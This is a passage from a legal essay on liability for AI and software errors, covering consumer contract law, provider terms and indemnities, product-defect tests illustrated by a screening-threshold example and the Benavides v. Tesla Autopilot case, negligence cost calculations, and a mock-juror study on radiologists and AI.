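Article 8(5) of Directive 2019/770 makes it harder for a provider to rely on a warning about errors, because consumers must accept any shortfall expressly and separately. According to the directive's recitals, ticking a box or pressing a button can be enough. For example, a provider could put a box next to the words "This assistant answers about 8 in 100 questions about medicines wrongly".

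Even a consumer who wins under this directive may not get much. They can have the service made to conform to the contract, get a price reduction or end the contract. On a subscription of 20 euros a month, a price reduction is a small sum. Whether they can also recover other losses depends on national law.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same accuracy warning as the American terms but no "as is" clause. OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care, and applies the liability cap and the indemnity only to business use. If it has acted with professional diligence, it disclaims responsibility for losses it causes, unless they result from its breach of the terms or were reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted the terms. Errors that OpenAI warns about are foreseeable, so the warning may help the user's claim. OpenAI could answer that the user caused the loss by ignoring the warning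 and relying on an unchecked output.

In the UK, section 47 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a trader from excluding or restricting its liability under the Act's quality standards for digital content, and section 65 prevents it from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A trader can still protect itself by disclosing a particular flaw before the contract is made, for example that the software "misreads about one handwritten date in 20". A general disclaimer such as "we accept no liability for errors" would not protect it.

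British businesses get less protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier that uses its own standard terms can limit its liability to a business customer only as far as is reasonable. In *St Albans v ICL*, the dispute over the faulty population count, ICL's terms capped its liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance and could not justify the much lower cap. The Court of Appeal agreed. If insurers keep excluding generative AI from their policies, low caps may become easier to defend in England. The 1977 Act may not help a British firm that uses ChatGPT under the individual terms, because OpenAI applies California law to business use.

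### People who never agreed

A contract binds the people who made it, but under American product liability law a disclaimer does not bar an otherwise valid claim for injury from a defective product, even if the injured person is the buyer. The New Jersey Supreme Court had earlier taken the same approach in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). Claus Henningsen bought a Plymouth in 1955. Ten days later, the steering failed while his wife Helen was driving, and the car hit a wall. The sales contract, which only Claus had signed, limited the remedy to replacing defective parts. The court refused to enforce the disclaimer and let Helen recover for her injuries.

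The UCC extends a seller's warranties to some people other than the buyer, such as members of the buyer's household, but their rights are subject to the terms of the contract. If the seller validly disclaimed a warranty, those people cannot sue on it either. An injured bystander is therefore better off suing in tort.

Suppose a hardware chain builds a shopping assistant on OpenAI's model. The assistant gives a customer wrong advice about wiring a heater, and the resulting fire injures a neighbour. The neighbour never accepted any terms, so neither OpenAI's liability cap nor its arbitration clause applies. The neighbour can sue both companies but still has to prove negligence or a defective product. The 2024 Directive goes further and prevents companies from using any contract term to exclude their liability to an injured person.

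OpenAI can still use its contract to pass the cost on. A business customer must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the customer's application or content, which includes the model's outputs. The liability cap does not apply to indemnities. If the chain pays OpenAI $60,000 a year and the neighbour wins $2 million from OpenAI, the chain may have to reimburse all of it. The chain would have an argument against this, because American courts often read indemnities narrowly when a company wants to be reimbursed for its own negligence. If the neighbour wins the $2 million from the chain instead, the chain can normally recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. Anthropic's business customers must cover a shorter list of claims, mainly those related to their own data or to prohibited uses. Anthropic indemnifies its customers only against intellectual property claims, so the indemnity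 does not cover claims over false answers.

Anthropic and Microsoft require all users, including individuals, to indemnify them for claims arising from the user's use of the service, while OpenAI and Google require this only of businesses. If a user publishes a false statement that Copilot wrote about a neighbour, and the neighbour sues Microsoft, Microsoft could try to make the user pay. Courts in the EU and the UK would probably find such a clause unfair to consumers and refuse to enforce it against them.

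When a user dies, the terms normally apply to a claim on behalf of the estate, because it is the user's own claim. Many states also let relatives sue for their own loss, and courts disagree about whether an arbitration clause that the user accepted binds those relatives. This disagreement matters in the suits over suicides after long conversations with chatbots.

A warning to users can weaken a claim by someone who never agreed to the terms and is not bound by them. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the defamation plaintiff had not agreed to any terms, but OpenAI's warnings to the journalist who read the false output helped its defence.

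## When is a software error a defect in product liability law?

A disclaimer rarely stops an injured person from suing the maker of a defective product, but that person must still prove the defect. Most American courts start from the categories in § 2 of the 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and the lack of that design makes the product not reasonably safe. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided those risks, and the lack of them makes the product not reasonably safe.

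A careful maker is therefore liable for a manufacturing defect, but has a good defence to a design claim if no better design was reasonably available. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* opens with a correction explaining that the 1998 Restatement's rule for design defects is more like negligence than strict liability. The essay adds that courts often treat the Restatement almost like a statute, but that claim goes too far for design defects. For example, Florida's Supreme Court refused in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) to make every plaintiff prove an alternative design.

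### Did the wrong output depart from the design?

Suppose a program that screens chest scans misses a patient's tumour. If the miss departs from the intended design, the maker is liable no matter how carefully it trained and tested the program. If a certain number of misses is part of the design, the patient must identify a reasonable alternative design, and none exists if the error is irreducible.

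The simplest argument for treating a tumour missed by a screening program as a manufacturing defect is that nobody wants the program to miss tumours. A better argument is the analogy to bottled drinks. A bottler knows that a few bottles in every million will have a weak spot, and can predict roughly how many will burst. Courts still treat each of those bottles as defective, and the bottler cannot defend itself by proving that its failure rate is low or unavoidable. Lawfare quotes one of Justice Traynor's reasons for this strictness, that manufacturing processes are often secret and beyond the public's understanding, and this reason also applies to software because patients know as little about how a company trained it.

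But a weak bottle differs from the bottles next to it, as an engineer can show by measuring the glass. The copy of the program that missed the tumour is identical to every other copy, so they would all miss it. In *Harduvel v. General Dynamics* (1989), a case about the wiring of a fighter jet, the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, distinguished the two kinds of defect by what the maker meant to build. The defect is in manufacture if the maker built something else by mistake, but if it built what it intended and the results were unwelcome, any defect is in the design. The developer of a neural network did not choose each of its millions of numerical settings, but it tested the finished network and decided to sell that exact network.

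The two readings differ on whether the unit of the product is one output or the whole program. As with merchantability, the program is the more convincing unit for a classifier, because its developer trains it to minimise average error over many examples and then sets a threshold knowing roughly how many cases it will miss.

Some software errors are clearly manufacturing defects, such as a file that arrives corrupted or a copy that a technician installs with the wrong threshold. A flaw that the maker never intended but that reaches every copy is harder to classify. Intel meant its Pentium chips to have a complete division table, but every chip lacked the same five entries. Courts that limit manufacturing defects to flaws in individual units would call that a design defect. The classification would have made little difference to a claimant, since a complete table was an obvious alternative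 design. The classification matters mostly for errors that nobody could have avoided.

### Choosing between misses and false alarms

If the error is in the software's design, many courts apply the risk-utility test. *Testing The Boundaries Of Product Liability For AI Products* (O'Neill and Damsky, 2025) lists the factors that New York courts consider, including the product's usefulness, the likelihood of injury, the availability of a safer design that keeps the product functional and affordable, the user's awareness of the risk, and the maker's ability to spread the cost of safety improvements.

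Suppose hospitals use a tool to screen a million people for a disease that 10,000 of them have. The provider can choose between two threshold settings. Setting A catches 90% of the sick people and clears 95% of the healthy ones, while setting B catches 95% and clears 90%. A miss costs $50,000 on average in treatment and worse health, and a false alarm costs $300 for a second test.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
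|---|---|---|
| Sick people missed | 1,000 | 500 |
| False alarms | 49,500 | 99,000 |
| Error rate | 5.05% | 9.95% |
| Cost if a false alarm costs $300 | $64.9 million | $54.7 million |
| Cost if a false alarm costs $600 | $79.7 million | $84.4 million |

Design B has 500 fewer misses than A but 49,500 more false alarms, or 99 for each miss avoided. If a miss costs $50,000, the two designs cost the same when a false alarm costs about $505. At $300 a false alarm, B is better, although its error rate is almost twice as high. At $600, perhaps because some patients need a biopsy, A is better. If a jury valued a miss at $500,000, B would be better unless a false alarm cost more than about $5,050.

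Every threshold leaves some errors, so an error alone does not show that the program's design is defective. The parties have to argue about which errors the provider should have preferred. A patient whose tumour the tool missed will argue for B, while a patient injured by a needless biopsy will argue for A. If each jury considered only the injury in front of it, the provider could lose both cases. Under the commentary to § 2, however, an alternative design that would have spared the plaintiff is not enough if it would have introduced other dangers of equal or greater magnitude.

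A patient whom the tool missed at setting A must also show that setting B would have found the disease. B would have caught 500 of the 1,000, which is exactly 50% and falls just short of the "more likely than not" standard. But a classifier normally gives each scan a score and raises an alarm when the score passes the threshold. If the hospital kept the scan and the provider kept that version of the program, an expert can check whether this patient's score would have triggered an alarm at setting B. By contrast, the buyer of an invoice reader that errs more often than promised usually cannot tell which errors were the extra ones.

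A better alternative would reduce both kinds of error. If a newer model caught 95% of sick people and cleared 95% of healthy people, it would avoid 500 of the misses at setting A without adding false alarms. If each miss costs $50,000, that saves $25 per screening, so a provider that kept selling the tool at setting A would struggle to justify not using a model that cost $10 more per use.

The alternative design can keep the same model and add a safeguard. O'Neill and Damsky imagine a health insurer whose software wrongly refuses to authorise an urgent heart procedure, and whose customer dies waiting for the appeal. They suggest that the family could propose human medical review in high-risk cases. That would leave the model's error rate unchanged but could prevent many of its errors from hurting anyone. A court would have to weigh this benefit against the delay and the cost of the reviewers.

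### Is it enough to disclose the error rate?

A provider might sell the tool at setting A with an accurate notice that it misses one sick person in ten. Under the commentary to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an older summary of the law that many states still follow, a seller could assume that people would read and heed a warning, and a product that was safe if they did so was not defective. The commentary to the 1998 Restatement rejects this. A maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product generally must do so, and cannot rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

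The Texas Supreme Court took the later view in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez* (1998). A tyre exploded while Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, was trying to mount it on a rim of the wrong size. A label on the tyre warned against this. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because the jury could find that a stronger design for the edge of the tyre would have prevented the explosion. The label was relevant to whether the tyre was reasonably safe, but it was not conclusive.

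The argument is stronger for screening software. Martinez could have obeyed the label, but the patient probably never sees the notice and could not tell from it whether their own result was wrong. If setting B is the reasonable choice, disclosing setting A's error rate should not protect the provider from liability.

A warning is more useful when the reader can act on it. If the provider tells the hospital that most of the misses are in patients under 40, the hospital can order a second test for that group. If no reasonable design would be safer, an adequate warning may be all the law requires of the maker. Courts have applied this idea mainly to drugs and medical devices, some of which the 1965 commentary calls unavoidably unsafe.

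### What consumers expect

Section 402A of the 1965 Restatement contains an alternative to the risk-utility test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than the ordinary consumer would expect. Where courts apply this consumer-expectations test on its own, as Florida courts may, a claimant could win a claim over an irreducible error, because they don't have to show that anyone could have built a better product.

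Under the consumer expectations test, whether a plaintiff wins depends on how safely people expect the product to perform. An ordinary user probably expects a program that converts drug doses to get every one right, so a single wrong dose would fall short. But few people have a clear idea of how often a program should find an early tumour. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform, and left the rest to the risk-utility test.

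A California appeals court applied that limit in March 2026 in *Harcourt v. Tesla*. A two-year-old climbed into a parked Tesla with its doors open and the key inside, and drove it into his mother (Axelrad, 2026, *The consumer expectations test does not apply to a toddler's operation*). She argued that no consumer would expect a toddler to be able to drive the car. The court held that the consumer expectations test did not apply and upheld the judgment against her. Claims about diagnostic errors will probably meet the same objection in California.

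### When a malfunction proves a defect

Some products destroy the evidence when they fail. Section 3 of the 1998 Restatement therefore lets a jury infer a defect without identifying it if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not caused solely by something else. Florida's version of this rule comes from *Cassisi v. Maytag* (1981), which involved a fire that started in a clothes dryer.

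*Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford in a case that relied on this inference. The owner of a modified Mustang, Robert Hetsler, was severely burned and lost his hands when the car exploded in 2017. He first said that he had been asleep in the car with the engine idling, and later that he had been driving it. Experts never determined the cause. The judges spent much of their opinion criticising Ford's arguments as inadequate and misleading, so the ruling may reveal less about the limits of the doctrine than the size of the award suggests.

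The inference works well for dryers because sound dryers almost never catch fire. Suppose one dryer in 10,000 is defective and has a 1% chance of catching fire, while a sound one has a one-in-10-million chance. If a dryer catches fire, the probability that it was defective is about 91%.

Suppose a sound copy of a screening tool at setting A misses 10% of sick people, but one copy in 20 is faulty and misses 30%. A single miss raises the probability that a hospital's copy is faulty only from 5% to about 14%. That is far too low for a jury to infer a defect, so the patient would need evidence of a pattern, such as a random sample of the hospital's results.

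A known error rate therefore protects the provider from this inference, but only for the kind of error that the rate describes. If the software in an insulin pump delivers a whole day's dose at once, a jury could reasonably infer a defect from that one event. The jury could do so even if every pump had the same software, because the commentary to § 3 allows the inference for design defects too. Its example is a new aircraft whose wings fall off in normal flight.

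### A crash with Autopilot engaged

American juries have decided few cases about injuries involving software that is expected to err. The most important so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead while the driver remains responsible. He pressed the accelerator, speeding up from 45 to 62 miles an hour, and then reached down for a phone he had dropped. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV, and the crash killed her and seriously injured him.

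In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided which claims against Tesla could go to trial. The plaintiffs argued that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, and asked her to reserve judgment because the technology was so new. Bloom called the argument "specious". Florida law limits manufacturing defects to faults in the particular unit, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from what Tesla intended.

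The judge let the design defect claim against Tesla go ahead. The software had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but the car neither sounded an alert nor braked. One of the plaintiffs' experts called this a malfunction. Tesla answered that it had designed the braking system to avoid cars ahead in the same lane, not the side of a stationary vehicle, so the system had worked as intended. Tesla's answer shows a weakness in defining a defect as a departure from the intended design, because the maker can describe its intentions narrowly.

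The plaintiffs did not need to prove that better software would have stopped the car. Tesla's manual said that Autopilot's steering was for highways and similar roads, but drivers could switch it on anywhere that resembled this rural road. Cadillac's competing system already worked only on roads it was designed for. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have monitored drivers more closely. McGee had lost access to Autopilot for inattention 23 times in three months, and he often got it back by pulling over, putting the car in park and driving off again. Bloom found enough evidence that this design made drivers complacent and let them rely on Autopilot where Tesla knew it was unlikely to succeed. An error that nobody can remove may therefore still support a design claim if the maker could have kept people from relying on the software where it errs most.

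Bloom also admitted only some of the tests that Tesla's expert had run, which were meant to show that no manufacturer's system in 2019 could have avoided such a crash. She excluded tests in which a car approached the back of another at 25 miles an hour in daylight, and admitted those in which a car approached the side of a vehicle at about 60 miles an hour at night.

Tesla had warned drivers extensively, writing in its manual that automatic braking might fail to operate or might operate at the wrong time, and that they should never depend on it. Tesla also argued that the danger of driving without looking was obvious. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which was less obvious given its name and Tesla's publicity. McGee knew he was responsible for the car but thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes.

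The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but did not mention that they could be injured or killed if they didn't. Bloom classed the messages as instructions rather than warnings. The manual did mention death, but McGee had not read it, and the plaintiffs had evidence that it was hard to find on the car's touchscreen, so Bloom let the jury decide whether the warnings were adequate. A chatbot's line telling users to check important information could fail in the same way as the screen messages, since it does not mention what may happen if they don't.

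In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. The defence law firm WSHB called it the first American verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune (2025), and had settled many similar cases or persuaded courts to dismiss them. In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026).

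Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where several groups supported it in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), joined by other business groups, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It also argues that braking for hazards outside the lane would make cars brake for things that are not there, and that drivers behind might then hit those cars. This is the same trade-off as in the screening example, and it is a fair objection to the claim that the car should have braked. It does not answer the claim that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads. That restriction would cause no false braking, though attentive drivers would lose Autopilot's help on other roads.

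The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) opposes the punitive award because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. State attorneys general have also asked the court to undo the verdict, Electrek reports, and a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March. Tesla has continued to settle suits. DaSilva's *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD* (2026) reports a June 2026 settlement over a pedestrian killed by a car using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system.

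### Does strict liability tax safety features?

A proposal published in July 2026 contrasts physical safety devices with AI ones. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate when its sensors register certain forces. If it does so and the passenger is still hurt, the airbag has not malfunctioned. But the developer of an AI safety feature typically sets a goal, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every harm the feature fails to prevent then departs from what the developer intended, so the developer is strictly liable for it, however good the feature is. According to the proposal, this taxes companies for adding imperfect safety measures.

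The proposed remedy is to return to the original meaning of § 402A. On this account, the section created a warranty in tort, separate from contract warranties, which a maker breaches when its product malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations. The injured person does not need a contract with the maker, and disclaimers have no effect. A court would compare the safety feature's performance with what consumers expected, not with the developer's goal. Consumers adequately warned of the inherent dangers would not expect perfection, so a single harmful output would not necessarily be a malfunction.

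Treating every failure of a safety filter as a manufacturing defect can act as a tax on installing one. Suppose a chatbot would give 1,000 seriously harmful answers a year, and a filter would stop 900 of them. A company that installs the filter would pay for the remaining 100. A rival without a filter has none that could fail, but if the filter was affordable and well known, leaving it out is a design defect. The rival should then pay for the 900 answers the filter would have stopped, so installing it is still much cheaper. But if the filter is so new that a court would not blame the rival for leaving it out, the rival pays nothing, while the company that cut the harm by 90% pays for the remaining 100 answers.

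The problem may be less serious than the proposal suggests. Judge Bloom rejected the manufacturing-defect theory in the one prominent case in which plaintiffs tried it. A developer can also state its goal as a rate, such as catching 90% of harmful answers, and then a single failure does not by itself depart from that goal. The business groups in the Tesla appeal complain of an "innovation tax," but the plaintiffs won on other theories, so a new definition of malfunction would not end that complaint.

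The remedy has the same weakness as merchantability, which is that providers benefit when consumers come to expect errors. A provider may find it cheaper to improve the warning than the product. The proposal requires the warning to be adequate, but even an adequate warning does not help a bystander like Benavides Leon, who never had the chance to read one. Courts could limit the problem by continuing to require a safer design wherever one is reasonable, regardless of the warning.

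Other scholars would not require a defect. According to LexBlog, many have concluded that AI systems are too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a defect, and that under mainstream tort theory the companies that sell them would then be strictly liable. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against applying that rule to all AI harms. Opacity is an obstacle for a victim who has to explain why a network missed a tumour, but less of one for a victim who only has to compare the results of two thresholds.

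The screening example also shows how liability for every miss could encourage too many false alarms. At $50,000 a miss, the provider would owe $50 million at setting A, $25 million at setting B and nothing if the tool flagged everyone. Flagging everyone would produce 990,000 false alarms, which at $300 each would cost patients and hospitals $297 million, and under the economic loss rule they could recover little of that in tort. No hospital would buy such a tool, but the provider would still have a reason to set the threshold lower than is best for patients. A jury that applies the risk-utility test can consider the false alarms as well as the misses.

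## What does negligence require of those who know the error rate?

People who sue over a design defect often claim negligence too. Negligence law covers conduct as well as the product, so a provider can be liable for skipping a test or ignoring complaints. It also applies to deployers, which usually had no part in designing the software.

The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill about AI, applies these elements to a hypothetical maker of navigation software for self-driving cars. To cut costs, the company releases the software without testing it adequately on construction zones. A car then reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping and badly injures a pedestrian. The company owed the public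 a duty of care and breached it, because a reasonable software company would have tested adequately. Causation is harder to prove than the analysis suggests, because the breach was the inadequate testing, so the pedestrian should also have to show that adequate testing would have led the company to fix the fault.

According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, courts often consider whether reasonable people should have anticipated the category of risk, not the particular outcome. A provider that measures 100 harmful errors per million uses has anticipated that category. If the errors are independent, it can also predict with about 95% confidence that the next million uses will produce 80 to 120 harmful errors.

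A company can foresee harm without being careless. A company that builds skyscrapers can predict that some workers will get hurt, however well it runs the site. Courts in Georgia and Hangzhou have likewise found chatbot providers not negligent over false outputs, although the providers knew that such outputs occur.

A provider with millions of scattered users does not legally intend harm merely because it knows its software will almost certainly harm some of them. American law treats harm as intended if the defendant knew it was substantially certain to follow, but the commentary to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* limits this rule to harm to a particular person or a small group in one place.

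### The cost of one more precaution

The usual test for whether a known risk was acceptable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and it sank with its cargo. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) times the loss (L), or B < P × L.

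Suppose a program causes 100 errors per million uses and each error costs somebody $10,000. A first precaution would cost $400,000 and cut the errors to 40. A further precaution would cost $300,000 and cut them to 20.

| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Errors left | Harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 100 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The first | $400,000 | 40 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
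| Both | $700,000 | 20 | $200,000 | $900,000 |

Negligence law requires the first precaution, because it costs $400,000 and prevents $600,000 of harm. It does not require the further one, which costs $300,000 and prevents only $200,000. The further precaution has to be judged on its own, although a claimant's lawyer could point out that the two together cost $700,000 and prevent $800,000 of harm. If each error caused more than $15,000 of harm, the law would require both precautions.

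A provider that skips the first precaution may owe damages for more harm than its carelessness caused. As with errors above a promised rate, it may be impossible to tell which 60 of the 100 errors the precaution would have prevented. Each error was then more likely than not avoidable, so all the victims could recover damages. If the precaution would have prevented only 40, none of the victims could. Many states soften this all-or-nothing rule for patients by letting them recover for a lost chance of a better outcome.

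Courts do not have to accept an industry's own view of which precautions are worthwhile. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, notes that American courts often rely on customs and standards, but that custom does not override reasonable practice. Its example is a 1932 tugboat case, *The T.J. Hooper*, in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand, who also decided this case, wrote that a whole industry may lag behind. Similarly, an AI company could not defend itself by showing that none of its rivals test their chatbots on children's medicines.

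In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court applied this reasoning to a known rate. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, which affected about one in 25,000 of them. A 32-year-old woman lost much of her sight, and the court held her doctors negligent because the test was cheap and harmless. At $4 a test, finding one such patient would have cost $100,000, which may well be worth it. But the court did not count the cost of following up healthy patients whom the test wrongly flagged. Most states have not followed the decision, and doctors can usually still defend themselves by showing that they kept to their profession's practice.

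Doing the calculation in advance can hurt a company in front of a jury. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), which concerned a Ford Pinto that caught fire, the jury heard that Ford had weighed the price of a safer fuel system against the expected harm. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The economist Kip Viscusi later found in experiments that mock jurors tended to punish a company more if it had done such an analysis. Providers may therefore be reluctant to write down the reasoning that the law expects of them.

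### Testing, warning, monitoring and updating

The recommended contract rule on hidden defects covers only those the provider knew about. Negligence law fills this gap by also holding the provider responsible for defects a reasonable provider would have discovered. The formula applies to the decision whether to test, too. If 500 test questions about children's medicines cost $5,000 and could reveal a 12% error rate, a company that sells medical advice has little excuse for skipping them.

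A provider must also take reasonable care to warn customers where the errors are concentrated, and this duty continues after the sale. Under the 1998 Restatement, a seller must warn about a danger it learns of later if a reasonable seller would, but it usually has no duty to recall the product. That rule assumes the product has left the seller's hands. A provider of cloud software can correct it for every customer overnight, so the burden of updating is much smaller, and courts will probably expect more from the provider.

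Rare errors are hard to monitor. If serious errors double from 100 to 200 per million uses, a random sample of 10,000 outputs will contain two on average instead of one, a difference too small to reliably tell apart from chance. A careful provider therefore also needs a way for users to report errors, and staff who read the reports.

### Who pays for the errors that remain

A provider that takes the first precaution has met its duty, but 40 errors remain, costing $400,000. The victims bear that cost under negligence, whereas strict liability would shift it to the provider.

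The provider would take the same precautions under either rule. Under strict liability it pays the total cost of whichever option it chooses, so it takes only the first precaution, which has the lowest total at $800,000. Under negligence it pays $1 million if it does nothing, $400,000 if it takes the first precaution and $700,000 if it takes both, so it again takes only the first. The economist Steven Shavell proved the general version of this result in 1980. The economic case for strict liability therefore depends on its other effects.

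The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much people use the software. Suppose running it costs another 40 cents per use. A competitive provider would charge 80 cents under negligence and $1.20 under strict liability. A customer who values a use at $1 will buy at the lower price, even though the use costs society $1.20. This matters most when the victims are bystanders, because a customer who bears the risk and understands it will already count the 40 cents of expected harm that the lower price leaves out.

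Strict liability also rewards precautions that no court would think of. Under negligence, a provider that could invent a $50,000 fix for half of the remaining errors gains nothing by looking for it, unless a claimant could show that a reasonable company would have found it. Under strict liability, the fix would save the provider $200,000. Strict liability spares claimants a costly dispute over whether the provider was careless, but it would give more people a reason to sue.

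The main reply is that strict liability may lead customers to choose a more harmful alternative. Suppose human workers do the same job for $1 per use and, even when careful, cause 90 cents of harm per use for which they aren't liable. If strict liability raises the software's price to $1.20, customers will choose the human workers, at a total cost of $1.90 per use instead of $1.20. For this reason, Abbott (2018) argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that the maker of an autonomous machine should face only negligence liability once it proves that the machine is safer than a reasonable person. He assumes that makers now face strict liability for such errors, which is doubtful in states where a design claim already requires proof of a better alternative.

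Some arguments do not depend on costs. *Just Strict Liability*, in the *Cardozo Law Review*, contends that people wrong others when they delegate the work of taking care to a machine that cannot perceive or act as a human would. Even if the decision to delegate was reasonable, they owe compensation for that failure. This explains why a victim of one of the 40 errors might feel wronged by a company that was not at fault, but it applies better to a robot nurse than to a program that reads invoices. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, prefers to keep liability based on fault and make fault easier to establish. His title adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a phrase courts use when an accident is itself evidence of carelessness. Logs of what a machine detected and did could make such disputes easier to settle than those that rely on a driver's memory.

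In *Untangling AI Liability*, whose abstract Robinette posted online, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that the use and the harm should determine whether negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation applies.

### The person, the computer and the fleet

Negligence law normally compares the defendant with a reasonable person. Software can outperform people on average and still make mistakes that almost nobody would make, so the outcome of many cases depends on the choice of comparison.

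Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposes judging self-driving cars by the safety of the whole fleet. The same software drives every car, so a single crash is weaker evidence than the fleet's combined record. Under his proposal, a maker meets its duty to program the cars with reasonable safety if testing before launch shows that the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, whatever the circumstances of a particular crash.

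Abbott uses the average only to decide which rule applies. Once the maker proves that its software is safer than a person, a court would judge the software's act in the particular accident, not its design. If Tesla predicted one death per 200 million miles and the true figure turned out to be one per 50 million, strict liability would return. (American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles.)

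Suppose human drivers cause 12 deaths per billion miles, while the software causes four, three of which any attentive person would have avoided. The maker owes nothing under Geistfeld's approach and pays for three deaths under Abbott's. The families of those three can fairly object that lives saved elsewhere do not excuse these deaths. A human driver who hit a pedestrian in plain view could not escape liability by pointing to an excellent record either.

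Defenders of the fleet approach can reply that software replaces one set of mistakes with another, and that a court that looks only at the strange new ones gives software no credit for the old ones it prevents. But a comparison with human drivers should include what they pay. If carelessness caused 10 of their 12 deaths, they or their insurers owe compensation for 10, so paying for three deaths under software would hardly discourage the switch.

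A rule that software must be a fixed number of times as safe as people can also excuse a maker for skipping a worthwhile precaution. If people made 250 errors per million uses at the task in the earlier example, the program with no precautions would be two and a half times as safe as people. It would pass, even though its maker had skipped a $400,000 precaution that would prevent $600,000 of harm. The average driver is also a low standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers and a reasonable person is neither. Geistfeld's requirement of double the safety partly corrects for this.

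Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, would count an AI system as negligent if its injury rate exceeds the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Suppose people drive 90 million miles with 90 accidents and AI drives 10 million with five. The combined rate is 0.95 accidents per million miles, and a new system with a rate of 0.7 passes. If AI later drives 90 million of the 100 million miles at the same rates, the combined rate falls to 0.55 and that system fails. The standard therefore tightens by itself as safer software spreads. A company whose rate moves from just below the combined rate to just above it also goes from paying for none of its accidents to paying for all of them.

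Abbott would eventually apply the computer's standard to people too. If a driver hits a child who ran out 150 feet ahead, and an automated car would have stopped in 100 feet, the driver would be liable however quickly they reacted. The rule would not apply if automation was unavailable or prohibitively expensive, or if the computer would have done no better. For example, a driver who skids on black ice would not be liable if self-driving cars handle ice badly, even if those cars are ten times safer overall.

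### Jurors who hear the error rate

Laypeople may already hold professionals to something like this standard. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues used 1,334 American adults as mock jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, then answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

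The researchers randomly assigned the participants to five versions of the story. In one, the radiologist used no AI. In the others, the AI either missed the abnormality too or detected it, and the participants either did or did not learn its error rate. The rate was the share of the AI's "all clear" results that are wrong (1%) or the share of its alarms that are false (50%). The percentages come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

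| What participants read | Sided with patient, brain bleed | Sided with patient, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI detected it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI detected it, 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who missed what the AI had detected fared worse than one who had used no AI. Disclosing the error rate helped the radiologist considerably in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, results changed by only six or seven points, and with about 130 people in each group, chance can easily produce gaps of up to about 12 points. Bernstein told Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and that hearing about its errors makes them more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it.

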